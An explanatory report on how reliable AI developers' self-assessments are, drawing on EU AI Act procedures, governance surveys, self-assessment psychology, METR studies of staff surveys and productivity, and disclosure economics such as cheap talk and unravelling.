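# The reliability of developer self-assessment in AI risk questionnaires and frameworks

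## What AI risk self-assessments are and who relies on them

In an AI risk self-assessment, a developer describes or grades the risks its AI system poses and the controls it uses to reduce them, such as testing before release or restricting access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Regulators, customers, researchers and the developer's own managers read these assessments, and they often act on the answers before anyone outside the company has checked them.

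The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, classes certain uses of AI in eight fields, including recruitment, education and policing, as high-risk. A developer may exempt a listed system from the Act's high-risk requirements if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. It must then register the system in an EU database and state which condition it relies on, under item 6 of the form set out in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. For example, a company that sells software for spotting duplicate job applications might enter "narrow procedural task". No official has to approve the answer before the exemption applies. A company that can claim none of the four conditions must meet all the high-risk requirements. These rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

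### Four forms and their readers

The registration form is a small questionnaire, the most common kind of self-assessment. Every developer answers the same questions, usually because a buyer or an authority wants to compare developers. Japanese ministries use check sheets when they buy generative AI (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*), and sellers must meet the testing requirements on the sheets to win the contract. American local governments send vendors the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet for a similar purpose. Developers' answers under the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, are public. Sometimes the person filling in the form did not build the system. Agencies in New South Wales must complete a state framework that includes a question about whether a system can be shut down without resistance,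 and an agency that bought its system can hardly answer that without asking the developer.

A maturity score condenses such answers into a grade for how fully an organisation has put its controls in place. In 2025 the software-security foundation OWASP published the AI Maturity Assessment, which organisations use to grade their own practices level by level. Its most likely readers are managers deciding what to fix next, though an organisation can also use a good score in its sales documents.

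A model card describes one model's uses, tests and limits. Cards for frontier models, the most capable ones, are much longer and are usually called system cards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes one with each major release. Outside researchers study these cards closely, and businesses that build products on a model rely heavily on its card because they often have no other account of its testing.

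A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one example. At least 12 companies had such a document by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. Regulators are among the readers, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. Much of a framework consists of promises, so readers have to come back later to check whether the company kept them.

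### From an unsigned answer to an outside audit

The same answer can have very different backing. An unsigned self-assessment, a web page or completed form that no named person vouches for, has the least. If it proves wrong, the reader may struggle to show who made the claim, or that anyone meant the reader to rely on it.

An attestation is a signed statement that a self-assessment is true, and the signer bears responsibility if it is not. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the provider (whoever puts a system on the market under its own name) signs a declaration of conformity for each high-risk system and so takes responsibility for its compliance. Signing does not itself add any scrutiny of the system, but the signer may re-examine it because they are now responsible for the declaration's accuracy.

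In a customer review, someone other than the developer examines the evidence. The buyer might ask for test records or run the system on its own cases. The Japanese guideline includes a verification step before release and another after a major model update. The depth of the review depends on what the seller is willing to show, and a small town buying a chatbot has less bargaining power than a national ministry.

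In a third-party audit, a body other than the AI's developer or the assessment's user does the checking. The EU already has such auditors for products, called notified bodies, which national authorities designate to assess whether a product meets the law. Schwab and colleagues found that outside the EU, independent checking of AI mostly comes from older regulatory regimes. The certification scheme of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, uses powers that its data protection commissioner already had. The Emirates' central bank has applied ordinary supplier management to AI, issuing guidance under which qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. In the United States, six companies have agreed under the voluntary White House Accord to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in December 2026.

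Testing by a government institute is similar to an audit, but the institute can lack the power to act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot compel changes to them. A more independent assessment also does not guarantee better evidence, because an auditor who reads only the developer's paperwork may learn less than a customer who runs the system for a week.

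### Where a self-assessment has legal effect

EU law prescribes self-assessment for most high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the AI Act's rules on conformity assessment, under which providers in seven of the eight listed fields must follow a procedure called internal control, with no notified body involved. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale match that documentation.

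Biometrics, the eighth field, has a stricter rule. A provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the official technical standards for meeting the law, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Unless the others arrive in time, biometric providers will need outside assessment in most cases.

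AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the assessment procedure in each product's own law. In July 2026 EU lawmakers confirmed that if that law lets a manufacturer choose whether to use outside assessment, a high-risk AI component does not by itself remove the choice.

They did so in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also delayed the high-risk requirements. These were due to apply from August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. As of December 2026, the internal-control route is therefore law, but no provider yet has to meet the requirements it would be used to check, so nobody can say from experience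 how well it works. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other seven fields. In deciding, it must consider how effective internal control has been and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

The provider's own judgement carries even more weight in the exemption from the opening example, because there it decides whether the requirements apply at all. Under the four conditions in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider must write down its reasoning before sale and give it to a national authority on request. But according to the European Commission's *General principles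 for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the system's purpose "as specified by the provider", so the provider supplies both the description of the system and the conclusion drawn from it.

Outsiders will see less of that reasoning than lawmakers first planned. The earlier registration form, preserved in Statewatch's *Annex II*, asked for a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. To cut costs, the Omnibus removed that summary and the list of countries where the system is on sale. A buyer or journalist who consults the database will learn which condition a provider claims but not why. Only an authority can get the reasons by asking, and it has to choose which providers to ask.

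In Canada, a federal department's self-assessment score has legal consequences. Before putting an automated decision system into use, the department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about its own project. Its answers about risk add up to a raw score. If its answers about mitigation earn at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw score by 15 per cent. The tool then converts the result into one of four impact levels. For example, a system with a raw score of 55 per cent of the maximum is at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. With enough mitigation points, its score drops below 50 per cent and it moves to Level II, where the system may decide alone. Departments publish the results, so outsiders can see the answers, but the score is only as reliable as those answers, which come from the department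 that wants to use the system.

### How common self-assessment is in AI rules

Schwab and colleagues give the widest count so far. They searched the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, India and Brazil, as of 30 July 2026. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, spread across sixteen of the jurisdictions. Ninety of the provisions provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. These groups overlap because some instruments offer a choice, so at least 16 provisions fall into neither.

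Each provision counted is normally one section of a legal or policy text. The researchers included a section only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something and specifies what. For example, a duty to audit every year did not qualify if the text omitted what the audit examines. The researchers worked from primary texts, used AI to help with much of the extraction, and had outside experts verify the findings for each jurisdiction.

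Not all of the ninety concern developers. Of the 136 provisions, 43 place a duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system, and 40 on providers. Many of the self-checks are agencies or firms assessing their own use of somebody else's model. The count also gives a long guideline split into many sections more weight than a short statute, even if the guideline is weak, and only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, impose evaluation on the company that built the model. The sample excludes the United States, China and voluntary industry commitments. The count does provide solid support for the narrower claim that when officials in these places write a rule about testing AI, they usually leave the testing to the organisation being tested.

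The results often stay with the developer too. In a separate analysis of provisions on assessing large-scale risks, the same researchers found that fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority.

### Why anyone uses them

There are decent reasons for developers to assess their own models. They know things no outsider does, such as what went into the training data and which tests the model failed during development. Some developers have also acted on unwelcome results. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models before release because their own testing could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons.

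Outside assessors are also scarce. When EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, they blamed late standards and delays in setting up national conformity-assessment arrangements. If the Act had required a notified body for every listed use, providers might have had to wait for one. Outside audits take time, and their cost weighs most on small firms. The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, and a developer's own staff can repeat their checks far sooner than an auditor who has to learn the system first.

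A company also learns from answering the questions. A team may not realize that it has never tried to shut its system down in the middle of a task until it has to answer a question about doing so. The company benefits even if no outsider reads the answers, and it may well benefit more in that case, because staff can admit a gap without the company losing a sale.

These arguments justify asking developers about their own controls, but they do not show that the answers are reliable. The argument from cost supports checking a sample of the answers rather than none.

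### Complete, accurate, and able to tell developers apart

A completed self-assessment is reliable if it includes everything the reader needs, its contents are accurate, and a developer with poor controls would have answered differently from one with good controls.

A developer's answers can be true but incomplete, for example if it reports the nine tests its model passed and omits the one it failed. Answers can also be inaccurate, either because the developer is honestly mistaken about whether a control works or because it is misreporting on purpose. These two problems need different remedies, because heavy penalties for lying will do little to prevent honest mistakes and better guidance will do little to stop deliberate misreporting.

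Self-assessment answers can be mostly accurate and still useless to a buyer. If a buyer asks 100 developers whether they can shut their system down at once, and 90 can and ten cannot but all 100 answer yes, the buyer cannot use the answers to identify the ten that lack the control. Only 10 per cent of the yes answers are wrong (the unsupported-yes share), but 100 per cent of the developers that lack the control claim to have it (the false-yes rate).

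A vague question can do the same damage even when every answer is true. Most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected name a kind of test but don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or the failure condition. Under such a provision, a developer that spent an afternoon on safety testing and one that spent six months can both truthfully report that they did it.

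## Why honest answers come out too favourable

A developer can answer in good faith and still rate itself too favourably. Suppose a compliance manager is asked whether her company can shut its AI system down quickly in an emergency. She answers yes because she has read the shutdown procedure in the incident policy and remembers an engineer presenting it last year. She doesn't know that the company has since moved half its service to a second cloud provider, which the procedure doesn't cover. She also took "quickly" to mean the same day, while the regulator who wrote the question meant within minutes.

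The manager answered honestly, but she treated a written policy as a working control, read a vague word generously, and was too removed from the engineers' work to know what had changed. App developers make similar mistakes when they misunderstand the questions behind privacy labels. The manager may also have optimism bias, a sincere tendency to judge one's own position better than it is.

These mistakes produce too many yeses across a questionnaire. The manager can answer yes on the strength of a document or a memory suggesting that the control exists, whereas she has to notice that something is missing to answer no, and there is rarely any paperwork to show her that. An untested control also looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it.

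### Policies on paper, described from the top

Companies' own reports show a gap between policy and practice. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed top executives at 1,000 large companies in early 2024. Nine per cent of the companies reached the highest of five maturity levels for policies, structures and training, but 0.8 per cent reached it for measures operating in their AI systems, such as bias mitigation or defences against attacks.

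The scoring explains some of that difference. A company earned partial credit for a partly built governance process but none for a partly rolled-out safeguard, so safeguards were likely to score lower. The survey supports the claim that many executives who report good policies do not report fully working safeguards, but it does not show how many policies exist only on paper.

Overlooking a risk can also raise a company's score in the survey. Executives first picked the risks they considered relevant to their company, then answered questions only about measures against those risks. A company that had never considered attacks on its model, for example, did not have to report that it had no defence against them. Companies that named more risks tended to have lower scores for working measures. Reuel and colleagues suggest that more risks make the work harder, which is plausible, but the survey's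 design could produce some of the same pattern by itself.

The choice of respondent can also make honest answers too favourable. The researchers wanted people who could see the company's whole strategy, so they accepted only members of top management. Such a person can say with authority whether the board has approved a policy, but probably relies on summaries from below to know whether engineers have put a particular safeguard into every relevant system. If each manager on the way up leaves out a few exceptions to keep the summary short, the executive can sincerely report full coverage when no engineer would claim it.

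### What people know about their own competence

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is the best-known work on how people fail to notice what they don't know. It reports four studies, of 65, 45, 84 and 140 Cornell University students, who took tests of sense of humour, logic or grammar and estimated how well they had done. The group of 45 took a 20-question logic test. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. On average, they thought they had got 14.2 answers right but had got 9.6.

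Their explanation is that in some fields, people need the same knowledge to do a task well and to notice when they have done it badly. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar won't spot a sentence that breaks it. AI safety testing seems to be one of these fields. A team that doesn't know how attackers get around a safety filter will probably write weak tests, see the filter pass, and report in good faith that it works.

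Critics object that part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. People's self-ratings track their scores only loosely, so any group selected for very low scores will on average have less extreme self-ratings, an effect called regression to the mean. If every student in a class guessed that they stood at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would seem to overrate itself by about 53 percentile points and the top quarter to underrate itself by about 23, even though the weak students had no less insight than the strong ones.

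The real figures from the logic test are close to those of that imaginary class. Students in the top quarter placed themselves at the 68th percentile, and those in the bottom quarter at the 62nd. An article in Scientific American argues that comparing students with their peers, rather than with their own scores, grossly exaggerates the weakest group's error. The essay *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* goes further and treats the whole pattern as a statistical artefact.

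Kruger and Dunning expected the objection and replied that regression alone should make the errors equally large at both ends, whereas the weakest students misjudged themselves by much more than the strongest did. That reply is not very strong, because regression combined with a general habit of rating oneself above average gives the same lopsided result, as in the imaginary class.

Their training experiment is better evidence. All 140 students in the last study took a test of ten logic problems, and half of them then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems. When the students looked at their own tests again, the trained students in the bottom quarter cut their estimate of their correct answers from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The true average for the bottom quarter was 0.3. The test scores had not changed, so regression to the mean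 cannot explain why only the trained students corrected themselves. The two bottom-quarter groups had only 37 students in total, but the result shows that people can miss their own errors because they lack knowledge. Researchers still dispute how much of the original gap comes from this.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for a buyer reading a questionnaire. Even on the critics' account, students who differed greatly in skill gave themselves nearly the same rating, so someone who had only those ratings could not have told the best students from the worst.

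Kruger and Dunning found that weak students did not lower their estimates of their own rank after seeing better work. They invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study back to mark five classmates' tests. The strong students raised their estimates, having learned that others did worse than they had assumed. A regulator who publishes good answers as examples might therefore get better answers mainly from developers who were already competent, though nobody has tested this on companies.

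Evidence from students at one university is limited, but reviews of other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Flawed Self-Assessment*, Dunning, Heath and Suls (2004) reviewed research on health, education and work. They found that people's ratings of their own skill were at best moderately related to their performance, and that other people sometimes predicted a person's results more accurately than the person did.

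Doctors are a closer comparison to AI developers, since they too are trained professionals whose errors can hurt others. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006), a review in the medical journal JAMA, found 17 studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with an external measure. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and seven showed a positive one. Several studies found that self-assessment was least accurate among the least skilled doctors and among the most confident.

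Unlike a doctor judging her own skill, a company filling in a questionnaire can answer some questions without self-insight by checking its records, such as whether a shutdown test took place in March. The psychology of self-assessment applies more strongly to questions that call for judgement, such as whether testing was adequate or a safeguard is effective.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

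Experienced people can also misjudge work they have just finished. In a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

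Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers outside the study had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without), so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. But they could not tell how AI affected their speed, because that meant comparing each task with a version of it they had never done. A developer asked how much a safety filter reduces misuse is in a similar position. Its staff see the system with the filter on and have to imagine what users would have done without it.

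The sample of sixteen programmers was small, and the uncertainty range for the slowdown was 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers also reported their own working times, though the researchers could check many of these against screen recordings. The gap between belief and measurement is large enough that it would remain even if either were off by a good deal.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that started in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to save returning programmers 18 per cent of their time and new ones 4 per cent, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without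 it.

Newer models have further changed how much AI speeds people up. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The 2025 trial is still useful mainly for what it shows about how people perceive AI's effect on their speed, though the evidence for that is thin. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had both asked people how much AI sped them up and measured it on the same people.

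The wording of the question also changes the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of the work instead of its speed produced medians of 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be honest, because a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster but may add little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

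Seven respondents reported a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. That knowledge may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the medians are weak evidence about technical workers in general.

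### Staff surveys as evidence on capability thresholds

Anthropic has used staff opinion to help decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards under the company's own rules. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 listed an internal survey of model use among the autonomy tests. The survey carried much more weight for the next model, Opus 4.6, because most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to argue that the model could not automate AI research.

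METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the company would have had a unanimous result in favour of low risk.

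The survey's wording was also biased towards favourable answers. Its introduction described employees' answers as a main input in deciding whether the model had reached the higher risk level. The key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer that implied higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard.

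But even fair conversations can bias a result if they are held only with people who gave the unwelcome answer. Employees who had misread the question and wrongly implied high risk got a chance to correct their answers, but those who had misread it and wrongly ticked the lowest box did not, so corrections could only move the total towards lower risk.

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. So a self-assessment can reach the right conclusion on inadequate evidence, and a reader who checks only the conclusion will not notice that the evidence was inadequate.

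Employees' own optimism about AI could make such a survey err on the side of caution. The programmers in the 2025 trial overrated what AI did for them. If Anthropic's employees also overrated Opus 4.6, they would have placed it closer to the threshold than it was. The coarse answer options, the framing and the selective follow-up all worked in the opposite direction, and 16 answers cannot show which influence was stronger.

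Anthropic has since run a larger survey, asking 130 employees in March 2026 how much the model Mythos Preview had increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, but according to The Decoder, the company thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research later in 2026, it used staff surveys as one source among several. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also examined performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

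### Surveys that set two self-reports against each other

*Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* (Mills, Duranton and colleagues, 2021), a survey by the consultancy BCG, reported that about 55 per cent of 1,034 organisations had less advanced responsible-AI programmes than they believed. These programmes are the policies and safeguards meant to keep an organisation's use of AI safe and fair. Each organisation surveyed had at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue.

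One person at each organisation, a manager or someone more senior, chose a label for the whole programme: no progress, principles defined, partially implemented or fully implemented. The same person then answered 21 questions about particular practices. BCG used those answers, not an inspection, to sort the organisations into four stages: lagging, developing, advanced and leading. An organisation had overestimated its maturity if its label was higher than BCG's assessment.

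The result therefore depends on how BCG matched its assessments to the labels, and its percentages suggest that it matched them strictly. Thirty-five per cent of respondents chose "fully implemented", and BCG judged that 54 per cent of these had overestimated, which accounts for about 19 of the 55 percentage points. Even if everyone who chose "principles defined" (11 per cent) had also overestimated, at least 25 points must come from people who chose "partially implemented". BCG placed only 14 per cent of organisations in its lowest stage, so at least 11 per cent of all the organisations called their programme partially implemented, reached the "developing" stage or higher, and still counted as overestimating. Many readers would consider a developing programme to be partially implemented.

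The audit firm Schellman reported a similar contrast in *Enterprise Reality* (July 2026), based on a survey of more than 500 leaders of American enterprises. Of these leaders, 74 per cent said that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27 per cent called their governance programme fully mature. These answers are compatible, because an audit checks whether an organisation meets a set of requirements, and an organisation can meet them with a programme that it still hopes to improve.

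Other figures from the same survey are better evidence of overconfidence than the headline comparison. Only 57 per cent of the organisations had a formal AI governance policy, and 44 per cent had documented procedures for AI incidents. If everyone answered all the questions, at least 17 per cent of respondents believed they could pass an audit even though their organisation had no formal policy, and at least 30 per cent believed this even though it had no documented incident procedures. The survey did not specify a particular audit, but a serious one would be very unlikely to overlook both gaps.

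BCG sells advice on responsible AI and Schellman sells audits, so both firms benefit when companies conclude that they are less prepared than they thought. That is a reason to look closely at which answers the two firms chose to compare, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Gaps like these show that the same people describe a whole programme more favourably than its parts, but not how often companies claim controls they lack. The detailed answers are also self-reported, and if respondents inflated them, the true gap is larger than either firm reported. It could also be smaller if a company has good safeguards that the questions did not cover. Someone would have to check for the controls at the companies themselves to measure how often they are falsely claimed.

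## What a developer gains by a favourable or silent answer

Honest mistakes would make developers' answers too favourable even if nothing depended on those answers. But developers usually have something at stake, such as a contract or an exemption from the EU's high-risk requirements. A developer that knows its controls are weak then has a reason to report strategically, choosing what to say or leave out for its effect on the reader, often without lying.

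Economists worked out the basic theory around 1980, mostly with sellers and investors in mind. They found that statements convey little when they are easy to make and nobody can check them, but that nearly all sellers reveal the truth when they can prove their claims and buyers treat silence as bad news.

### When saying yes costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot verify it. Suppose a town asks a developer whether its chatbot has a working safeguard against leaking residents' data. The town gains €100,000 if it buys a chatbot with the safeguard and loses €200,000 if it buys one without it. The developer earns €50,000 from a sale either way, and only the developer knows whether its chatbot has the safeguard.

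If the town trusted a yes, a developer without the safeguard would also say yes, since that earns it €50,000 and costs nothing. The town knows this, so it ignores the answer and relies on what it knows about how many developers have the safeguard. If 80 in 100 have it, a purchase gains the town €40,000 on average, so the town buys and gets an unsafe chatbot one time in five. If only 60 in 100 have it, a purchase loses €20,000 on average, so the town buys nothing. The 60 developers with the safeguard then lose sales because the town cannot tell them from the other 40. Longer or more emphatic answers would not help them, because the other 40 could give the same answers.

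In general, answers can be worthless when the speaker wants the same decision from the listener whatever the truth is (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, MIT lecture slides). They can convey more when the two sides' interests partly agree. For example, a developer may want a customer to use its system more widely than is prudent, but not so widely that an embarrassing failure becomes likely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in such cases the speaker in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and that the listener can learn more as their interests grow closer.

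An example from Wolitzky's slides, adapted here to AI, shows why the bands appear. A developer's safeguards deserve a score of 0, 25, 50 or 75, and the buyer wants to use the system for that percentage of its work. The developer always wants the buyer to use it for about 19 percentage points more. If the buyer believed exact scores, a developer that deserved 0 would claim 25, because that would lead to use only about 6 points above the level it wants, whereas the truth would lead to use about 19 points below it.

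A question with fewer possible answers can get an honest one. Suppose the four scores are equally common and the developer may answer only "none" or "some". A buyer who hears "some" will use the system for 50 per cent of its work, the average of the three higher scores. That is 31 points more than a developer at 0 wants, so that developer prefers to admit that it has no safeguards. This is a reason to distrust fine gradations in an unchecked maturity score, since a self-assigned 3.7 out of 5 may show only that the developer is not at the bottom of the scale.

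Buyers can believe some claims even from a seller who cares only about making a sale. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and does not mind which one the buyer takes. It can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An AI vendor might similarly be honest about which of its two models has the stronger safeguards, even though buyers would learn nothing from its claim that both are strong. But if the vendor earns slightly more on one model, it has a reason to recommend that one.

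### When a developer can prove its claims

Now suppose that four developers, A, B, C and D, can each prove at no cost how good their safeguards are, and that none of them can forge the proof. Their systems are worth €100,000, €40,000, €20,000 and €10,000 to a buyer. The buyer knows these four values but not which developer has which, and pays whatever it believes a system is worth.

If all four stay silent, the buyer pays each of them the average, €42,500. A can get €100,000 by showing its proof, so it does. The buyer now knows that A is not among the silent developers and lowers its offer to them, which gives B a reason to speak, and so on.

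| Developers still silent | Buyer's offer to each silent developer | Who gains by showing proof |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | €42,500 | A, who gets €100,000 |
| B, C, D | €23,333 | B, who gets €40,000 |
| C, D | €15,000 | C, who gets €20,000 |
| D | €10,000 | Nobody |

D gets €10,000 whether it speaks or not, and its silence identifies it. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that it works even with a single seller, if buyers assume the worst that the seller's statement allows. In Grossman's example, if a seller says that a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a developer that says it tested "at least three"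 kinds of attack probably tested three.

Grossman assumes that buyers can check every claim for free after the sale and that sellers therefore do not lie. He notes that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world fails this condition, since nobody can say what "best" means. A developer's claim to have "robust safeguards" fails it for the same reason and is therefore cheap talk, even if it appears on the same form as a test date that an auditor could confirm.

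When a quality is hard to prove, Grossman suggests that the seller offer a guarantee against a failure the buyer can easily observe. A carmaker cannot readily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and a buyer should be suspicious if it refuses. An AI vendor could promise to pay for any leak of customer data. Guarantees work less well for rare disasters, because the buyer may wait years for evidence and the vendor may be unable to pay if a disaster happens.

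Most AI questionnaires fall between the two theories, because a developer filling one in can usually lie but may face consequences later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these theories as the two ends of a continuum, with lying without consequences at one end and being unable to lie at the other.

### Why silence survives in AI

Some developers may stay silent because proof costs money. If an audit cost each of the four developers €10,000, A and B would still buy one. C would not, because it would be left with €10,000 after paying, less than the €15,000 it gets by staying silent alongside D. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, slides from a Stanford course, Smith attributes to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia the general result that firms disclose only if their news is good enough to justify the cost.

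Smith adds that disclosure does not change the average price, so firms as a group lose whatever they spend on it. The four developers receive a total of €170,000 whether they all disclose or none does, and only A earns more when everyone discloses. The other three would be better off if nobody could prove anything, which may help explain why an industry resists an audit rule that its best firm would welcome. This calculation assumes that the quality of the safeguards is fixed. If an audit rule led developers to improve them, buyers would pay more and some of the three might gain.

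Unravelling also requires readers to penalise silence, and many do not. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who could choose whether to disclose private information shared good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. If the buyer in the example went on offering €42,500 to every silent developer, only A would disclose, and D would collect €32,500 more than its system was worth. A town that buys a chatbot every few years, and never hears about the tests its vendor skipped, gets hardly any feedback. Some buyers understand the silence but buy anyway because they need the product.

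Developers may lack the evidence themselves. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would cost them nothing to release. One answer, which Smith works through, is that outsiders can't tell a manager who has bad news from one who has no news. Suppose four more developers join the market, with the same range of quality as the first four, but they have never tested their safeguards and cannot prove that they haven't. Even if proof is free, C and D can now gain by staying silent, because the buyer can't tell them from the untested developers. The buyer pays each silent developer €33,333, so B still discloses, but C earns €13,333 more than its system is worth and D €23,333 more. The untested developers also receive €33,333 each, although their systems are worth €42,500 on average.

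In Smith's version, more bad news stays hidden as genuine ignorance becomes more common. Ignorance is common in AI because many vendors build on another company's model. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that these vendors often cannot see what data went into the model. If a rule requires every developer to run a particular test and keep the result, developers can no longer credibly claim not to know that result.

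Candid answers can also help a developer's competitors and expose it to lawsuits. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers with some commercially sensitive information disclose selectively. According to Smith's slides, disclosure also depends heavily on whether good news for a firm is good news for its rivals. A developer may keep quiet about a cheap way to block misuse because rivals would copy it, or about a filter's failure because a written admission could be used in court. Vendors in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public-records requests.

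Some good developers leave questions unanswered to keep information from competitors, so a reader who assumes the worst about every silence will misjudge them. This reason for silence is weaker if the developer can answer in confidence. It is also weak for simple facts, since it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning the date of a shutdown test.

### What strategic reporting looks like from outside

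Suppose a developer has run ten tests of how often an attacker can make its chatbot reveal customers' data. The attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the mildest test and 30 per cent in the harshest. The developer's policy forbids release if the success rate in any test exceeds 5 per cent. A buyer asks for evidence that the chatbot protects data, and the developer wants the sale.

The developer could lie and write that no test exceeded 5 per cent. A false statement may look normal, so an outsider will discover it only by checking it against other evidence, such as the test records, the behaviour of the live system or an employee's account. That comparison shows only that the answer was wrong. To tell a lie from an honest mistake, the outsider must also find out what the person answering knew at the time.

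The developer could instead describe its encryption and staff training accurately and leave out the attack tests. This is selective disclosure, and every sentence of the answer would be true. To an outsider it looks like a gap, either a blank field or a subject that last year's report covered and this year's does not. Gaps are easier to see when every developer has to answer the same questions.

A developer can lower its reported leak rate by defining a leak narrowly. If it counts a leak only when the chatbot reveals a full name together with an account number, the rate might fall from 30 per cent to 4. Signs of this include a definition narrower than the word's ordinary meaning, no definition at all, or a reported leak rate that falls while customers keep complaining about leaks.

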